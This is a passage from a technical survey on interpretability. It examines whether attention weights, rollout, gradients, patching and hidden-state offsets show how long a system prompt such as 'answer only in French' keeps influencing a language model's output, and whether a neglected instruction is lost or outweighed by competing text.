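Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the ranking results convincing but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, which showed that other weights could produce those predictions, but the new weights were usually less informative. They gave each set of weights to a simpler network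 that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of accuracy, with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer *an* explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

These results carry over to transformers only in part. Jain and Wallace could swap weights without changing anything else because the recurrent network had already processed the text before the attention layer. In a transformer, changing the weights in one layer changes the vectors, and therefore the weights, in the layers above. Attention is also the only way for information to move between tokens in a transformer, so shuffling the weights would probably do much more damage. Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, by contrast, sorted news articles almost as well with equal weights (0.960) as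 with learned ones (0.964).

Jain and Wallace suspected that the rankings were poor because a recurrent network's hidden state at each word also contains information about the surrounding words. A large weight at "waste" therefore need not mean that "waste" itself mattered. The same problem applies to transformers, because above the first layer the residual stream at each word also contains information about other words.

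### Why weight and influence come apart

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, and the size of that vector depends on more than the attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at token $t$ as

$$y_t = \sum_j a_{t,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = v_j W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the head's input at token $j$, $v_j$ is its value vector and $W^O$ is the matrix that converts it to the width of the residual stream. Token $j$ therefore contributes a vector of length $a_{t,j}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose an instruction token has a weight of 0.05 and a transformed value of length 8, while an attention sink has a weight of 0.80 and a length of 0.1. The instruction token contributes 0.40 and the sink 0.08. The instruction token has a sixteenth of the sink's weight but contributes five times as much.

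Differences this large may be unusual. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the transformed value vectors in BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. Within a head, the standard deviation was on average 22% of the mean, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times the shortest. Weight and length were most clearly mismatched at sinks. BERT gives very large weights to the separator, a marker that divides passages, but the transformed values there are small. The larger the weight on a separator, the smaller its value tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when no other token is useful. Its weights must sum to 1, so they have to go somewhere, and putting them on a small value adds little to the head's output.

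Sinks also make attention to other tokens harder to interpret. If a sink's share rises from 50% to 80%, the share left for all other tokens falls from 50% to 20%. An instruction among them could lose 60% of its share because the head is contributing less overall, even if the instruction's weight relative to the other non-sink tokens stays the same.

Contributions from different heads can also cancel. If one head attends to "French" and adds 3 units along a direction that favours French words, and another attends to the same token and subtracts 3, the instruction gets plenty of attention but has no net effect along that direction. Adding the lengths of the two contributions would wrongly give 6. Kobayashi and colleagues' method can avoid this error if one adds the heads' vectors before measuring the length. Heads also interact in less direct ways. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*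 (2022) reports that removing most heads other than those that drive in-context learning appeared to increase it. The suggested reason is that the damage made ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens for in-context learning to predict.

Finally, information from different positions mixes as it moves up the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention weight. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four, and 0.29 in the last. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that, in a small transformer trained on number theory, the input position with the largest causal effect received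 less than 1% of the attention in the head examined, and one of the two positions with the most attention was not among the ten with the largest effects.

### Following information through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to allow for mixing. Attention rollout averages the weights over all heads in each layer to give a matrix $W_{att}$. It then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries each token's own vector upward:

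$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last gives an estimate of each input token's share of the final vector. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path from a later token back to the instruction, then adds up the results for all the paths.

In a hypothetical two-layer model, token 5,000 puts 2% of its attention on a one-token instruction in each layer. In the second layer it also puts 60% on token 3,000, which put 50% of its own attention on the instruction in the first. Rollout halves each attention weight and assigns the remaining 50% to the token's own residual stream, so the path through token 3,000 contributes 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%. Token 5,000's direct attention to the instruction in the second layer adds 1% if the instruction token attends only to itself in the first. Token 5,000's first-layer attention to the instruction, carried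 forward in its residual stream, adds 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%. If no other token attended to the instruction, rollout gives the instruction a total of 9%, compared with a raw weight of 2%.

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow through. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the relayed path now counts for 25%, and the total is 27%. Flow is slow to compute, since doubling the length of the text can multiply the work by 16.

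Both methods seemed to work well in the verb model. By the last layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out a word, and flow had 0.70. But the raw weights in the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69, so the gain over the best raw measurement was tiny. In a larger pretrained model that classified sentiment, no method correlated with gradients above 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, not with any established way of assigning relevance.

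Attention rollout assumes that attention weights are proportions of information, that half of every vector comes from the residual stream, and that value vectors and feed-forward layers can be ignored. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models with a causal mask, both rollout and attention flow are biased towards the first tokens, because more positions can attend to them. System prompts are usually at the start, so without a correction, rollout would tend to exaggerate their influence.

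### Measuring the effect on the output

Gradients measure an effect on the output rather than the movement of information. For each instruction token, the gradient shows how a chosen output, such as the probability of the next French word, would change with a tiny change to that token's input vector. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines gradients with a relevance score for each head, removes negative contributions and traces the rest through the layers.

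A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and losing an instruction is a large change. If a model gives the next French word a probability of 0.999, the slope of that probability with respect to the word's score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The gradient would be almost zero even if deleting the instruction would switch the answer to English.

Experimenters can test a larger change by blocking attention from chosen later tokens to the instruction and observing the output. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) shows why this is more informative than the attention weights. In that study, a set of learned vectors served as the model's prompt. Attention to them peaked at 25% in layer 7 and fell to 2% in the final layer. When the researchers blocked attention to the vectors, accuracy fell to what the model achieved without them. Someone who looked only at the final layer, as Marwah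 and colleagues did for their fatigue index, might have concluded that the prompt hardly mattered.

The effect of blocking attention to an instruction depends on which tokens lose access to it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question and found that the model still answered, though sometimes differently, because the tokens in between had relayed the question's content. *CASE* (2026) proves that in reasoning models, an instruction can still affect answer tokens that can't attend to it, through the reasoning in between. Blocking attention only from the last position therefore measures what that position reads directly from the instruction and misses what other tokens relay.

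One way to test an instruction's influence is to block attention to it from a chosen layer upwards. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) used this method to find the layer by which a model has encoded the task of translating into a particular language. If the model still translates when the upper layers can't attend to the instruction, the lower layers must already have passed on enough information.

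Blocking attention to an instruction's tokens can also remove more than the instruction. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) found that in models that handle images and text, cues from both converge at those tokens, so blocking them would remove the cues too. The causal mask prevents this problem for a system prompt at the start of the context, because its tokens can't attend to anything that comes later.

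The most direct approach is to compare the output with and without the instruction. As Xiang did for hidden states, the experimenter fixes the text $c$ that follows the prompt. The experimenter then scores a fixed continuation $y$ of $m$ tokens under the instruction $I$ and a replacement $I'$:

$$E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid I, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid I', c, y_{<t})\Big]$$

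If the instruction raises the probability of every token in $y$ from 0.4 to 0.5, $E$ is about 0.22. If it makes no difference, $E$ is 0. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) uses this kind of score on answers that follow a fixed passage of reasoning, and points out that the activations can differ even when the text is the same. The tokens in $c$ can carry different information under the two prompts, so $E$ includes relay as well as direct reading, but excludes influence through the choice of words.

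Deleting an instruction shortens the text and shifts every later token's position, so replacing it with another of the same length gives a better comparison. As with patching, $E$ then measures only the effect of the differences between the two instructions.

### Do the weights predict compliance?

The best case-by-case test used instructions that forbid a word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The model's most probable answer broke the rule 624 times. Rana measured attention at the point where the model was about to answer, averaged over heads and layers, and compared the probability of the forbidden word with and without the rule. In the questions where that word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the rule, the results were:

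| Measurement | Rule broken | Rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the forbidden word in the rule | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Attention to "Do not" | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Attention to the question | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Fall in the forbidden word's probability due to the rule | 0.19 | 0.90 |

Attention was nearly identical whether or not the model complied. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" slightly less often in failures (90%) than in successes (93%), though one might have expected the opposite.

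Rana advises developers to monitor probabilities instead of attention, but the fall in probability in the last row of the table is a weaker predictor of failure than it looks. In a failure, the forbidden word was the model's top choice, so its probability with the rule in place had to be high. Among questions where the word had a similar probability before the rule was added, the fall therefore had to be smaller in failures. Rana acknowledges part of this problem. The comparison measures the rule's effect, but it isn't independent evidence of what causes failure.

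The null result for attention is more useful, but the prompts were too short to test dilution, and averaging over heads could have hidden a few specialised ones. Replacing a single layer's attention output with its value from the run without the rule changed the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.10, so no one layer's attention at that position accounted for the rule's effect.

Experiments with robots gave similar results. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, attention to the words that distinguished one instruction from another correlated at −0.01 with the robots' success, across 48 combinations of model and instruction. The confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.21, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) added corrections to the instructions of robots that were failing. The corrections received between 0.41 and 1.03 times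 as much attention as the original instruction, depending on the model. No model did clearly better with a correction than with the opposite correction, even when the correction got as much attention as the original instruction.

More attention to an instruction can accompany worse results. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that its solution already met. Models then failed some of these problems. The researchers measured attention by finding the smallest set of tokens that received half of a head's attention. They calculated the fraction of that set that belonged to the constraints, then divided it by the constraints' share of the text. If constraints make up 10% of the text but 30% of the set, the score is 3. The division corrects for much of the effect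 of the constraints' length. On maths problems in seven models, the score was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, especially towards the end.

Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints disrupts reasoning. The extra attention could equally be a symptom, if models attend more to the constraints after their reasoning goes wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues saw larger drops in attention when reasoning had made compliance worse. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the failures in Qi and colleagues' study were wrong answers rather than broken constraints.

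*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives stronger evidence that attention can rise without having an effect. Researchers altered models' activations to make the models mistake the topic of a request. Attention to the true topic in the instruction rose to 3.7 times its normal level, but the models still mistook the topic. Removing attention to the true topic had an effect in normal runs but not in altered ones. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, of five messages inserted into a model's context, the one that drew the most attention had no effect on behaviour, though this comparison used only 36 matched cases.

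Raising attention to an instruction has mixed results. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) argues from an idealised model of rule-following that a boost increases an instruction's influence relative to competing text. But more influence evidently doesn't guarantee better compliance. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, report that two such methods lowered accuracy on IFEval from 73.5% to 66.7% and 59.7%, while variants of the same methods raised it to about 76%.

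Attention weights can still help predict how much a passage affects the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats each head's weights as a separate feature and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing a passage from the context. The predictions were about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. The usual average's poor performance may therefore come from counting every head equally. Low attention can also indicate that a passage has little effect. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), models that searched for information paid little attention to old search results, and hiding those results often left accuracy unchanged.

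### What a falling attention curve shows

Suppose one head's attention to each token of "answer only in French" falls from 10% at token 50 to 1% at token 5,000. With a complete cache, the instruction's value vectors are the same at both points, so the length of each token's direct contribution through that head also falls tenfold. The head therefore reads less from the instruction at token 5,000. Differences in the size of value vectors matter when comparing the instruction with other text, but they don't affect this decline.

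An average over heads doesn't support even that conclusion, because attention might fall in many heads with small value vectors while it rises in one with large value vectors. The curve for a single head also doesn't show that the instruction has less influence on the output, because other heads may now carry the instruction, later tokens may relay it, or the remaining 1% of attention may be enough. Xiang calls attention weights a misleading proxy for a prompt's influence. Even if the model does slip into English, the curve alone can't show that reduced attention caused it.

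Comparing two instructions on the same text is a better measurement. For the French example, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Fix a conversation of 5,000 tokens that ends with a long English quotation from the user, so that either language could plausibly come next.
2. Score the same French reply under "answer only in French" and under "answer only in English", and calculate $E$.
3. Calculate $E$ again with attention from the reply to the instruction blocked.
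4. Repeat both measurements with shorter and longer conversations.

If $E$ stays high while attention falls, the attention curve understates the instruction's influence. If $E$ stays high even with attention blocked, relay is enough to maintain that influence. If $E$ falls towards zero, the instruction no longer influences that reply, except through any effect it had on the wording of the conversation so far.

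## How long does a prompt keep influencing the hidden states?

Scoring one reply under two instructions measures how much the instructions influence the output. Xiang made the same kind of comparison inside the network, placing the same text after two different prompts and measuring how much the hidden states still differed at each layer. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset.

### Measuring the offset

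The main experiment used 400 pairs of prompts from public text collections, 100 of each of four kinds: a sentence and the same sentence with one word changed, two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Most prompts were about 30 tokens long. Each pair had eight continuations, all passages from Wikipedia. Xiang compared the residual streams at doubling distances after the prompt, from 16 tokens to 1,024 in Pythia models and 2,048 in Qwen2.5 models.

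The offset shrank approximately as a power of the number of tokens $t$ since the prompt:

$$\delta_l(t) \approx C\,t^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ sets the initial size of the offset at layer $l$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it fades. With $\alpha = 1$, a text ten times as long leaves a tenth of the offset, which is how fast a prompt's share of attention eventually falls if all tokens score equally. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it leaves $10^{-0.6}$, or about a quarter. In the last layer measured, the exponents were:

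| Model | $\alpha$ untrained | $\alpha$ trained | Offset left after a tenfold longer text, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.36 | 0.66 | 22% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.33 | 0.58 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.58 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.55 | 28% |

Beyond the first few layers, the trained models had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the same architectures with random weights. So training made the prompt's influence fade faster. In untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a linear probe could still detect a one-character change to the prompt after 512 tokens, but in the trained model it couldn't.

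A bigger change to the prompt produces a bigger initial offset, but the offset fades at about the same rate. In trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word. Paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, at 0.59.

Xiang averaged the offset over the continuations before measuring its size, so these exponents describe only the part that was the same whatever text followed. The full offset faded a little more slowly in the later layers of trained Pythia-160m, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57. Some of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in the offset's direction from one text to another.

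### Would an instruction fade as fast?

At $\alpha = 0.6$, about 6% of the offset at token 50 would remain at token 5,000. It would be risky to apply that figure to an instruction like "answer only in French", because most of the prompts were ordinary sentences, such as one about rain in Paris, followed by unrelated text. The weather in an earlier sentence doesn't help a model predict an encyclopedia article, but an instruction about which language to use remains relevant as the model writes.

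The continuation does affect the rate. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the Wikipedia passages, the later layers of trained models forgot the prompt more slowly. In the last layer of Pythia-1b, the exponent for a one-word change fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests, but did not test, that coherent text gives these layers recent material worth attending to, which displaces the prompt. Text that keeps referring back to the prompt might slow the forgetting further. In a small preliminary test, continuations the model wrote from the prompt gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human text, which is some evidence against a large effect.

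The study also comes from one independent researcher and covers only models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. None of the models used to measure $\alpha$ was instruction-tuned, and Xiang notes that a system prompt's influence may fade at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue. The curve can't be safely extrapolated past the measured range. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decline slowed between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.57. In the first layer, this slowdown seems to come from attention that oscillates with distance, so the curve might steepen again.

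A single exponent may also miss the part of the offset that matters for compliance. The offset combines differences in every direction of activation space, so a small component that favours French could persist while the much larger remainder fades, with little effect on the total.

### Direct reading and relay

Information about the prompt can reach a late token directly or by relay. Xiang describes both in a simplified model where every token gets equal attention:

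$$\delta_l(t) = \delta_{l-1}(t) + \frac{g_l}{P+t}\left(P + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{l-1}(j)\right)$$

The prompt has $P$ tokens, and the gain $g_l$ is how strongly layer $l$ passes on what it reads. Inside the brackets, $P$ is the direct contribution and the sum is the relayed contribution. In the first layer the sum is zero, because the continuation's tokens are still identical in both runs. In the second layer it is about $g_1 P \ln\frac{P+t}{P}$, which is $g_1 \ln\frac{P+t}{P}$ times the direct contribution. For a 30-token prompt and a gain of 0.66, the value Xiang fitted to untrained Pythia-1b, the two contributions are about equal after 100 tokens. After 1,000 tokens, the relayed contribution is 2.3 times as large. Both are shrinking by then, but the relayed contribution shrinks more slowly.

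The same pattern appeared in untrained Pythia-160m. In layer 11 of 12, relay made up 97% of the squared late offset and barely faded, with an exponent of 0.01. The direct contribution faded faster, with an exponent of 0.68.

Relay weakened early in training. The overall exponent in layer 11 was 0.36 before training, 0.41 at step 128, 0.52 at step 256 and 0.68 at step 512, close to its final value of 0.66. The rise came between roughly 0.3 billion and 1 billion training tokens, as attention became less even. By step 512, relay in that layer was fading with an exponent of 0.38. Attention sinks can't have started this weakening, because the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention until step 1,000. Xiang tracked these steps in only one small model.

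At the end of training, the split between the two paths is harder to interpret. In layer 11, the direct part faded with an exponent of 0.41 and the relay part with 0.23, but their sum faded faster than either, with an exponent of 0.63. This is possible because the two parts had come to point partly in opposite directions. For example, if the direct part shrinks from 3 to 2 and the relay part from −2 to −1.8, their sum falls from 1 to 0.2, a drop of 80%, although neither part has lost more than a third. Xiang therefore treats only the sum as reliable in fully trained models.

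Other experiments suggest that how much a model relies on relay depends on the information. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used activation patching on stories about what people liked and disliked. When no irrelevant text followed the phrases that expressed a preference, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching those phrases. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed them, the ratio was 1.15, so the model relied more on the relayed summary as the distance grew.

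Names behave differently. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) stopped the answer position from attending to a name but let it attend to the surrounding words, which had already attended to the name. The model mostly gave wrong names or no name. The surrounding words evidently helped the model find the name but did not store it. An instruction such as "Answer in French" may be more like a sentiment, which a few dimensions can summarise, than an exact name, but neither experiment tested an instruction.

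Relay also makes it harder to delete text from a model's memory. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) hid a source passage's entries in the key-value cache after a Qwen model had processed the text. On 366 of 373 questions, the model kept the answer style it had used with full access to the source, compared with 211 when the researchers recomputed the text instead. Traces of the source in the later tokens' cached vectors could explain this, although the analysis doesn't separate the possible routes of influence.

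### What the theorem proves

Xiang also proves that a prompt's influence must eventually vanish if the text that follows is held fixed. The proof covers transformers with ordinary softmax attention that normalise the input to each part of a layer, as most current models do. It requires attention scores to stay within fixed limits and the vectors entering the normalisation to stay clear of zero. For a model with $L$ layers, the final offset then satisfies

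$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C_L$ depends on the model but not on the text. Dilution supplies the division by $t$, and each round of relay can add at most one logarithmic factor. The influence of the prompt on the next token, given the text so far, vanishes at the same rate. The title's "no-hair theorem" refers to a result in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

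The bound is too loose to be useful for texts of the lengths Xiang measured. For a 12-layer model, a 30-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of text, the fraction alone is about 3 trillion, before multiplying by $C_L$, which can grow exponentially with depth, whereas the vectors entering the final normalisation in trained Pythia-160m typically have a length of about 120. Xiang acknowledges this limitation, and the theorem doesn't predict the exponents Xiang measured in trained models.

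An offset can shrink toward zero without ever reaching it. *Language Models are Injective* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely never lead to identical hidden states, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and real models round their numbers.

### Over-squashing and the advantage of coming first

The earlier paper *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason rounding matters. It proves that certain different inputs produce final vectors that grow arbitrarily close as the text gets longer. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the final vectors for a string of ones and the same string with an extra one was near the limit of numerical precision at around 50 digits. Strings of varied digits had to be longer before their vectors became that close, so ordinary prose should be less vulnerable than a repeated symbol.

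Barbero and colleagues also studied over-squashing, a term from graph neural networks for the loss of information when too much of it has to pass through a bottleneck. In a transformer, everything that affects the next token has to end up in one final vector. They derived an upper bound on how sensitive this vector can be to each input token. To calculate it, they multiplied the attention weights along each path from the token to the final vector, with an allowance for the residual stream, and added up the results for all paths.

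Information from early tokens can reach the last position by far more paths than information from later ones. In a five-token text and three layers, the first token has 15 paths and the last token has one. This fits a test in which Gemini 1.5 had to report the first digit of a zero followed by many ones, or the last digit of many ones followed by a zero. It did much better on the first digit, and began to get the last digit wrong at around 300 digits. But the proof treats attention weights as independent of the input and gives only an upper limit on influence, so a token with more paths won't necessarily have more influence.

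Later studies also found an advantage for early text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking favours early positions more strongly in deeper networks, while encodings of relative distance partly offset this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive how influence varies with position. The resulting profiles are often U-shaped, with the most influence at the two ends of the text, and the predictions closely matched measurements across 30 combinations of model and dataset. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) found a U-shaped profile in Pythia, the model family in which Xiang saw prompts fade.

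The two findings are compatible because a profile compares positions within one text, while $\alpha$ compares texts of different lengths. A system prompt could have five times the influence of an average token in both a 1,000-token text and a 10,000-token text, even if its absolute influence is three quarters lower in the longer text.

### Adding attention to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang added a bonus of $s\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the prompt's attention scores, where $q$ is the position of the token doing the reading. At full strength ($s = 1$), this cancels the loss that a growing text would cause if all tokens scored equally. For token 1,000 and a 30-token prompt, it multiplies the weight of each prompt token by about 33 relative to the other tokens. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long passage at the start of the continuation. The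 cost was the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These are the results for layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m:

| Strength $s$ | $\alpha$, bonus on prompt | Rise in perplexity | $\alpha$, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The placebo also slowed forgetting slightly, presumably because the first tokens of the continuation relay information about the prompt. The real bonus had a much larger effect, so it did more than disturb the model.

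Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting and that no second mechanism is needed. The second claim is too strong, because the test shows that restoring attention restores influence, but not that dilution caused all of the lost attention. In the trained model, the full bonus still left exponents of 0.11 to 0.29 across the layers. Removing the rest took a separate correction for each head, fitted to stop its attention to the prompt from falling for any reason, including a learned preference for recent text. That correction raised perplexity by at least 140% and made the prompt's influence grow with distance.

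Xiang then tried the bonus on the two Qwen2.5 chat models with the instruction to answer only in French. At $s = 0.5$, the share of 2,048-token samples that stayed entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% in the 0.5B model. In the 1.5B model, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the bonus. A constant bonus with the same average worked as well in the 1.5B model and made it repeat the instruction less. With the bonuses, 56% to 69% of the 1.5B model's outputs discussed the instruction in their second half, up from 19%.

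A more natural test gave smaller gains. The 1.5B model wrote a story over eight turns, with an English-speaking user asking for each new chapter, and it could end its replies at any point. Without a bonus, 78% of 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. The growing bonus raised this to 84% at a strength of 0.1 and 91% at 0.25, and constant bonuses with the same averages gave 84% and 88%. The largest gain was four conversations, so Xiang rightly calls these differences trends.

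The gain in the 0.5B model may reflect a very small change at each token. Suppose the model has the same chance of slipping into another language at every token. That chance must be about 1 in 1,750 for 31% of samples to reach 2,048 tokens without a slip, and about 1 in 33,000 for 94% to do so. A faint influence on the hidden states could therefore matter a great deal over a long answer, and we can't tell from an offset shrinking to a quarter of its size whether the model will still comply. Qwen2.5 may also be unusually prone to such slips, since *OLA* (2026) observed more mid-response switching in Qwen2.5 than in the other models it tested.

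### The text already written as a second carrier

One of the main ways a prompt affects later output is through the words the model chooses, and holding the continuation fixed removes this effect. In freely written text, the classifier Xiang used could detect the prompt's language but not single-word changes, paraphrases or differences of genre. Language remained detectable because the text already written carried it forward.

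The theorem limits the prompt's remaining influence on each token separately, but the sum of those limits grows without bound, so small effects could still add up over a long answer. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that only the text carries that influence.

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured how the prompt's remaining influence on word choice changes as text accumulates. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then recorded the probability of each token in the same poem under a reworded request to write it, and under a prompt that presented the poem and asked for a rating. On average, the rating prompt changed a token's probability by 0.034 and the reworded request by 0.010. For the rating prompt, they fitted the change at token $x$ as

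$$y = 0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016$$

which falls from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100. Half the effect survives a tenfold increase in length, twice the quarter that an exponent of 0.6 would leave, though probabilities and hidden states needn't fade at the same rate.

The fit can't show whether the influence dies out. The confidence interval for the final constant, the level at which the effect would settle, runs from 0 to 0.0165, and the upper end is about 40% of the effect at token 10. Marklová and colleagues also tested four other models, and in two of them, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the curves for the two kinds of prompt did not converge within the 100 tokens.

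The difference between two prompts' effects can also fade because the text that follows makes the prompts redundant. Three lines into a poem about a hedgehog, a model can infer the form and subject from the lines themselves, so it will favour similar next words whichever prompt came first. The same would happen with "answer only in French" after a long stretch of French, even if the model could still retrieve the instruction perfectly.

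Text can carry a mistake forward in the same way. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) looked at the points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching language. A token in the wrong language ranked first 57% of the time, but one in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. A single unlucky choice could put the wrong language into the text the model would continue from. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that in long tasks, a model's earlier errors similarly made later ones more likely. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance significantly, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything earlier, and a system prompt would have to stay in context.

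## Is a neglected instruction lost, or outweighed by other text?

A model that slips from French into English may have stopped reading its instruction, or it may still be reading it while other text pushes harder towards English. At token $t$, let $r_t$ be the amount by which the instruction raises the score of a French next word over an English one, and let $c_t$ be the amount that everything else adds. As a simplification, the model prefers French as long as

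$$r_t + c_t > 0$$

Suppose the instruction adds 3 and the other text subtracts 1. The model switches to English if the instruction's contribution falls to 0.5 (loss), or if the instruction still adds 3 but the other text now subtracts 4 (interference). "Loss" here means that too little of the instruction reaches the current token, even though the stored keys and values stay intact.

| | Loss | Interference |
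|---|---|---|
| Attention to the instruction when the model disobeys | Lower than when it obeys | About the same |
| Information about the instruction in later activations | Weak or absent | Still there |
| Adding neutral text | Makes compliance worse | Changes little |
| Replacing competing text with neutral text of the same length | Changes little | Restores compliance |

Boosting attention to the instruction can't distinguish a lost instruction from an outweighed one, because a larger $r_t$ can make up for a weak signal or overcome a strong competitor. The gains that Xiang and Li and colleagues got this way are therefore compatible with both explanations. Both can also happen at once, since a long English quotation takes attention from the instruction and also makes English output more likely.

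### Finding the right letter and still answering wrongly

The most direct test uses a memory task called N-back. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. With N = 2, the last letter of "r t k t" is a match, but the last letter of "t r k t" is a lure because the earlier "t" is three places back.

In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained small transformers on this task. Attention concentrated on the correct position during training, but it was more spread out when N was larger, and they suggested that this dispersion might cause the decline in performance. If so, information would be lost because the model would take too little from the correct letter.

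In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested this idea against interference in 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Each prompt had a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 letters, with the correct answers to earlier letters filled in. Gong measured performance with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, where 0 is chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, the models typically accepted as matches 79% of lures one place too near or too far, but only 4% of other non-matches.

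Gong used activation patching to find the five most important attention heads in each model, then examined the matches each model missed. In the median model, those heads attended to the wrong place in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In most of the other misses, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

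The models' residual stream also contained the information needed to reject lures. At N = 2, a linear probe on it separated matches from lures almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.63 for the models' own answers. Even when a model accepted a lure, the probe usually identified it as one.

Gong then changed the activations. Sharpening attention in the top three heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the letter identity from every earlier letter except the correct one raised it by 0.60, mostly by reducing false alarms. Removing a random set of directions of the same size had almost no effect.

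A simple model shows how this could work without any change in the signal from the right letter. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of the other letters' content that the experimenter removes, then

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\,\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\,\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

$S$ is the separation that the right letter produces, and $\beta$ is the bias from the other letters, which is negative because lures push non-matches towards "match". $\sigma_D$ is the noise from the other letters, and $\sigma_z$ is the remaining noise. With $S = 2$, $\beta = -0.5$ and $\sigma_D = \sigma_z = 1$, removing half of the competing content raises d′ from 1.06 to 1.57. The formula predicts that removing all of it would help even more, but in the experiments this helped less (0.46).

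### How strong is the case for interference?

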